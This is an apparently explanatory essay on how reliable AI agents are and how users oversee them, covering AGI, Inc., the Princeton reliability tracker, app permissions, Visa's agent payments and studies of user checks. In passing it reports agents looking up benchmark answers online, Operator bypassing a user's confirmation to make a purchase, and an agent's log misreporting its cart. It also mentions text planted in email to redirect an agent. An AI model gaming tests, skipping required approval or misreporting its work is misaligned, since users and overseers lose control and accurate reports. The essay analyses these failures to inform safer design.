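where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

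In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.80. The most accurate succeeded 80.0% of the time and scored 0.85. That small difference understates the improvement for users, because the least accurate agent was mostly consistent at failing. A score of 0.85 still implies that on between 16% and 23% of the tasks, the most accurate agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same request. Higher averages have not removed the variance that Garg described in 2023. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models before them but no more reliable.

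Agents handled faults much better here than in Kara and colleagues' experiment, keeping between 81% and 100% of their normal success rate when tools failed. The kind of fault may explain much of the difference, because a tool that returns an error gives the agent something definite to respond to, while a broken web page may seem to leave it no way to continue. Rewording the request hurt some agents more than tool failures did, and the most accurate agent lost about a tenth of its successes.

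The results also bear on Garg's argument in *Everyday AGI*, an essay for AGI, Inc., that working 90% of the time on trivial demonstrations is not enough and that an agent should hand control back to a person when a task is beyond its ability. To do that, the agent has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. The Princeton team asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. When a success was paired with a failure, the most accurate agent had given the success the higher confidence only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and the best figure for any agent was 75%. An agent with such unreliable confidence ratings would hand back many tasks it had done correctly and keep many it had got wrong.

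Rabanser and colleagues also found that wrong charges and refunds were every model's most common rule violation in τ-bench, although serious violations were rare. This supports Garg's decision to set a higher standard for payments. The evidence is limited because 26 tasks is a small number and the airline agents used software tools instead of clicking through web pages. The team also found agents looking up GAIA's answers on copies of the test posted online, and had to block those sites.

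### Errors between agents

Garg expected reliability to get worse when several agents work together. Answering a question in the lecture, he said that n agents have about n² lines of communication, so error grows quadratically.

He was right about the possible connections. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four agents have 6 pairs and ten have 45. If every pair exchanges messages, and each exchange is equally likely to go wrong, the expected number of misunderstandings grows in proportion to the number of pairs. But a developer doesn't have to connect every pair. If nine workers communicate only with one manager, the ten agents need only nine connections, and the expected number of misunderstandings grows in proportion to the number of workers.

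Later in the same lecture, Garg discussed such hierarchies and noted their weakness, that information gets lost each time one agent passes it on. A deep hierarchy has fewer connections but longer routes, and the losses compound along those routes as errors do over steps. His quadratic rule, for which he cited no measurements, describes the worst arrangement.

### Loops, levels of autonomy and human override

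Garg named looping as the second big problem, after reliability. An agent that has gone to the wrong restaurant's page may try the same thing again and again, and he worried mainly about the money this wastes on computing. A limit on the number of steps caps that cost, and Kara and colleagues stopped the agent on REAL after 25. But an agent can do damage within the limit if the action it repeats affects other people. An audience member said his email agent had got into a loop and sent the same investor five emails.

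Garg borrowed a scale of five levels of autonomy from self-driving cars. At levels 1 and 2, a person is in control and the agent assists, as when a code editor suggests the next lines. At level 3, the agent does most of the work while a person watches and corrects it. At level 4, nobody takes part in the task itself, though there may be automatic safeguards or remote staff. His example was Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco. At level 5, there is no monitoring.

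The scale describes who is in charge but doesn't measure whether the agent is reliable enough for that role. A company can run an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks at level 4 simply by removing the person. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. They write that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

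For agents already in use, Garg wanted live monitoring, audit trails that record every operation, and human override, in which the user or a remote operator takes control and corrects the mistake. An audit trail can show why the investor received five emails, but only after the agent has sent them. Monitoring could catch the second email if somebody is watching or software detects the repetition.

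Garg compared override to a driver taking the wheel from Tesla's Autopilot. A driver is in the car watching the road, but the user of a web agent may have left it running in the background, as Garg had hoped people would use MultiOn. The agent can also make a payment with one click. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case from early 2025 in which Operator bypassed the user's confirmation and bought a dozen eggs for $31. Override was little use there because the user had no reason to think a purchase was about to happen.

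## 2026: Permissions, payments and approval on personal devices

By 2026, AGI, Inc. was building agents for phones as well as websites. At the Mobile World Congress trade fair in March, it showed one working with Lenovo's assistant, Qira. The agent booked a restaurant, ordered a ride and went through checkout screens on Android. In *AGI Inc. Demonstrates Prototype Mobile-Use Agent Platform at MWC*, Garg stressed that the agent used the same screens a person would, because he considers special connections to each app brittle. He called the demonstration a controlled proof of concept, not a product announcement.

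Garg described reliability as the bottleneck for phone agents, which have to finish whole workflows across several apps and handle changes to those apps. Booking a ride is easy because it involves one app, one destination and one price. Planning an evening out may involve a restaurant app, a calendar and a ride app, and a wrong address can pass from one to the next, as in Garg's earlier example of a calendar and an Uber.

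Garg compared the goal to handing your phone to a friend while you drive. Approval would be difficult in that situation, since a driver can answer a spoken question but can't safely read a checkout screen.

A reporter tried AGI, Inc.'s Android app, then in private beta, for the Tom's Guide article *I found the future of Siri in iOS 27*, published in April. The app uses a vision model to read the screen and find buttons and text fields, and it controls the phone through the phone's accessibility features. AGI, Inc. trained the model by reinforcement learning on many interfaces, including its own copies of DoorDash and LinkedIn. Booking an Uber took about 15 seconds, and the app asked for approval at the final transaction, much as MultiOn had at checkout.

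The company told the reporter that it keeps a "user in the loop" and makes sure actions are reversible. Keeping the user in the loop requires deciding which actions are substantial enough to need approval. A purchase clearly is, but so is a message to an employer, or a change to an account's recovery address that could lock the owner out. Whether an action can be reversed depends mostly on the app, and when it can't be, approval is the main protection left. A customer can cancel a ride, sometimes for a fee. The reporter also had the agent take a photo and post it to his Instagram story, which is harder to take back.

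Google previewed its own phone agent in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026). The agent starts only on the user's command and stops when the task is finished, but it works in the background while the user does something else. As with MultiOn's background runs, this makes it more important for the agent to check with the user before the last step.

### App permissions and the ladder of trust

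In his 2026 interview with TechTarget, Garg said one of the biggest things missing from agents was trust that they would do what they were told. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that competes with his own for some of the same users. He said it had many security and privacy problems and left the user with "almost zero control".

His alternative is to let the user choose which apps the agent can open. A user might allow Uber and DoorDash but not a banking app, and change the list later. If the phone's software enforces the list, it protects the user much better than an instruction in a prompt, because text planted in an email can't make the agent open an app it has no access to.

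The list controls which apps the agent can use but not what it does in them. Uber and DoorDash usually have a saved card, so an agent with access to them can spend money without opening the banking app. The Tom's Guide reporter had once asked another company's agent for six Diet Cokes on Amazon and nearly bought $2,000 worth of Diet Coke-themed mini-fridges. A spending limit or a glance at the total would have prevented that order, but blocking his banking app would not have.

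Garg expects people to widen these permissions gradually. In *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 episode of the podcast *Ascend: Stories of Scale*, he described trust as a ladder, with users first letting an agent manage a calendar or email, then order food and book restaurants, and only later handle money. He said an agent probably shouldn't work in a banking app yet.

The order of the steps is questionable. In his Stanford lecture, Garg had grouped email and calendars with payments and bank details, all needing close to 99.9% reliability, but now email and calendars came first. The lecture's grouping seems better, because many services send password resets by email, so access to an inbox can give access to other accounts. A good record with calendars is also weak evidence that the agent will buy the right thing.

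Garg also gave privacy as a reason for trust, arguing that users can give the agent passwords and card numbers if the models run on the phone, because the data never goes to the cloud. Running locally would keep screenshots off the company's servers, but it wouldn't stop the agent from typing a card number into a fraudulent page. In April the beta still ran on AGI, Inc.'s cloud processors, and Tom's Guide expected local operation within six months. Garg's bet on small models that run on phones was the main subject of *Infinite Slop*, a September 2026 episode from the podcast network TWiT, on which he was a guest.

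### What Visa authenticates

Garg announced a partnership with Visa in August 2025. In *AGI, Inc announces partnership with Visa to transform agentic commerce*, he said it would make purchases by agents secure, "with close to 100% reliability". He did not name the Visa product involved, but Visa's system for such purchases is Visa Intelligent Commerce. From the descriptions Visa gives developers, a purchase works roughly as follows:

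1. The user registers a card, confirms their identity with the card's issuer and creates a passkey, a cryptographic key tied to their device.
2. Visa issues a token, a substitute for the card number that only this agent can use.
3. The user tells the agent what to buy and approves the instruction with the passkey.
4. The agent requests payment credentials for a specific merchant and amount. Visa checks that the request matches the approved instruction.
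5. The merchant asks for payment, and Visa checks that this matches the credentials.

Visa also requires agents to register, and validates an agent's digital signature when the agent requests the credentials. Users can set spending limits, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*.

These checks should work well against a stolen card number, an impostor agent or a merchant that charges too much, because they establish who gave the instruction, which agent is paying, how much and to whom. They don't establish whether the agent chose the right item, so a ticket for the wrong day from the right airline at the approved price could pass all of them. "Close to 100% reliability" may therefore be a reasonable aim for the payment, which is only the last part of the task.

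Visa's design may also leave a gap when an app already has the user's card. In that design, the agent gives the merchant new credentials through a guest checkout, a web form or a direct software connection. If the agent instead presses the order button in a ride app, the app can charge the saved card as usual, probably without Visa's checks on the agent.

In November 2025, AGI, Inc. said its system let agents use passwords and card numbers without exposing them to the language model. The company also planned to record the user's authorisation for each payment, as proof of consent for the merchant, the card issuer and the payment provider. The records would help resolve disputes, but not always in the user's favour, because a customer who approved the wrong flight without noticing would still be on record as having approved it.

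Visa announced a similar partnership with OpenAI in June 2026. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that the companies had not said when it would launch, which merchants would take part or what the checkout would look like. OpenAI had scaled back an earlier attempt to put agent checkout into ChatGPT.

### A 90% beta, 30% of a workflow and 95% of decisions

Garg gave TechTarget three figures that seem hard to reconcile. He said a start-up could release a beta that was perhaps 90% working. He warned companies that in some cases agents could automate only 30% of a workflow, leaving people to do the rest. When asked how much decision-making organisations would hand over to AI, he said over 95%.

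The 90% refers to an unfinished product, and whether it is acceptable depends on what is in the other 10%. It is a nuisance if an agent can't yet sort search results, but an agent that sometimes pays the wrong person shouldn't be in a beta with real payment cards. In *Everyday AGI*, Garg had said that working 90% of the time on trivial demonstrations was not enough. These views are consistent only if the beta's users know what is broken and the agent asks before doing anything with serious consequences.

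The 30% figure is about work that agents can do now, while the 95% figure is a forecast about decisions. Garg supported the forecast by saying that smart leaders already use AI to find blind spots, but asking for advice is different from handing over a decision. The forecast seriously conflicts with his view that trust is missing if it means that AI will make 95% of decisions, but not if it means that AI will advise on them and people will make them.

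The 95% figure is also less dramatic than it sounds because it counts every decision equally. If an agent buys something in twenty steps and asks for approval only at the last one, it makes 19 of the 20 decisions, or 95%, but the user still makes the only one that spends money.

AGI, Inc.'s *Meet AGI-0* advertises "over 99.9% reliability on your custom workflows". Establishing that figure would take thousands of trials on each customer's workflow. Garg, the company's founder, was more cautious on the podcast, where he said it would still be perhaps two years before everyone trusted agents for everything.

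### How well people check an agent's work

Approval protects a user only if the user notices the mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when an agent should ask for approval. They first watched eight people use three agents for five tasks, including travel planning and filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked being asked only at the end. When a result was wrong, people usually reread the agent's history from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

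The researchers turned this pattern into a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time. In a simplified version, a check is worth making when

q · R > c

where q is the chance that the agent has just made a mistake, R is the time that finding it now would save, and c is the time the check takes. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and an early correction saves three minutes, a check saves 18 seconds on average, so a ten-second check is worthwhile. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the check saves under two seconds and isn't.

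Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, with intermediate checks and with confirmation only at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. This is good evidence that asking for confirmation only at the end is a poor design for long tasks. But the gain depends on the agent making a fair number of mistakes, and the model assumes that an answer is clearly right or wrong. The study also measured time, which isn't the main concern when a mistake is serious.

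People also miss errors that are in front of them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots and asks for approval before irreversible actions. In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got these results:

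| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these are not typical failure rates. In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The other two tasks needed no irreversible action, so a rule about approving purchases would not have applied to them, though a family could still waste money on passes because the sum was wrong.

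The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People did best at finding errors with a summary built around what the task required, and found the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The effect sizes are uncertain because only 12 people took part, but the results are worrying because they suggest that a clearer display can make users more confident without making them much more accurate.

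Habit would probably make this worse. The people in the second study knew their job was to decide whether the answer was correct. Someone whose agent is right 99% of the time will approve about 99 good purchases for every bad one and has little reason to read the hundredth request as carefully as the first, so people may supervise better agents less carefully.

### A flight on the wrong date

An agent asked for a flight from San Francisco to New York on 4 July might select 9 July instead. Zhou and colleagues saw this kind of error in their first study, where an agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

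If the agent stops at the checkout and shows the airline's own page, a user who reads it will catch a wrong date and lose only a few minutes. But the page also lists the airport, times, baggage, seat and price, and a user who looks only at the price will miss the date.

If the agent bases its summary on its own log, the summary will show 4 July, and even a careful user will approve it. The user's passkey then confirms that the instruction is genuine, and the airline and price match. The payment passes every security check and goes through, even though the ticket is wrong.

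In an earlier check, made just after the agent picks the date, the user confirms one fact instead of ten, before the agent compares flights for the wrong day or looks for a hotel to match. The check has to show the date from the page, since a question based on the log would repeat the error. The final approval is still necessary because the agent could change the date later by going back to the search.

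The early check can be worth making even with a good agent, because a mistake can waste the price of the ticket. Suppose the agent gets the date wrong 1% of the time, the user misses a wrong date at the checkout one time in five, and a nonrefundable ticket costs $300. Without the early check, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.2 × $300, or 60 cents per booking. A ten-second check costs about 6 cents of the user's time at $20 an hour, so it pays for itself if it catches a tenth of the errors the user would miss at the checkout. It would not pay for itself on a shopping cart that the user can empty for free.

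### Whether approval is temporary

In a round of quick questions at the end of the Ascend podcast, the host asked Garg whether having a human in the loop was "just a temporary comfort blanket before full automation", and he said yes. A one-word answer is weak evidence of his views, but it fits his ladder, on which users stop supervising as trust grows. It fits less well with his December 2024 statement that an agent should not be fully autonomous.

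Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give a reason to expect that agents will continue to need some human approval. Their participants often changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working, and some altered the plan after seeing its first answer. The traveller who asked for 4 July might prefer the 5th if it cost half as much, so even an agent that never clicks the wrong date would have to ask.
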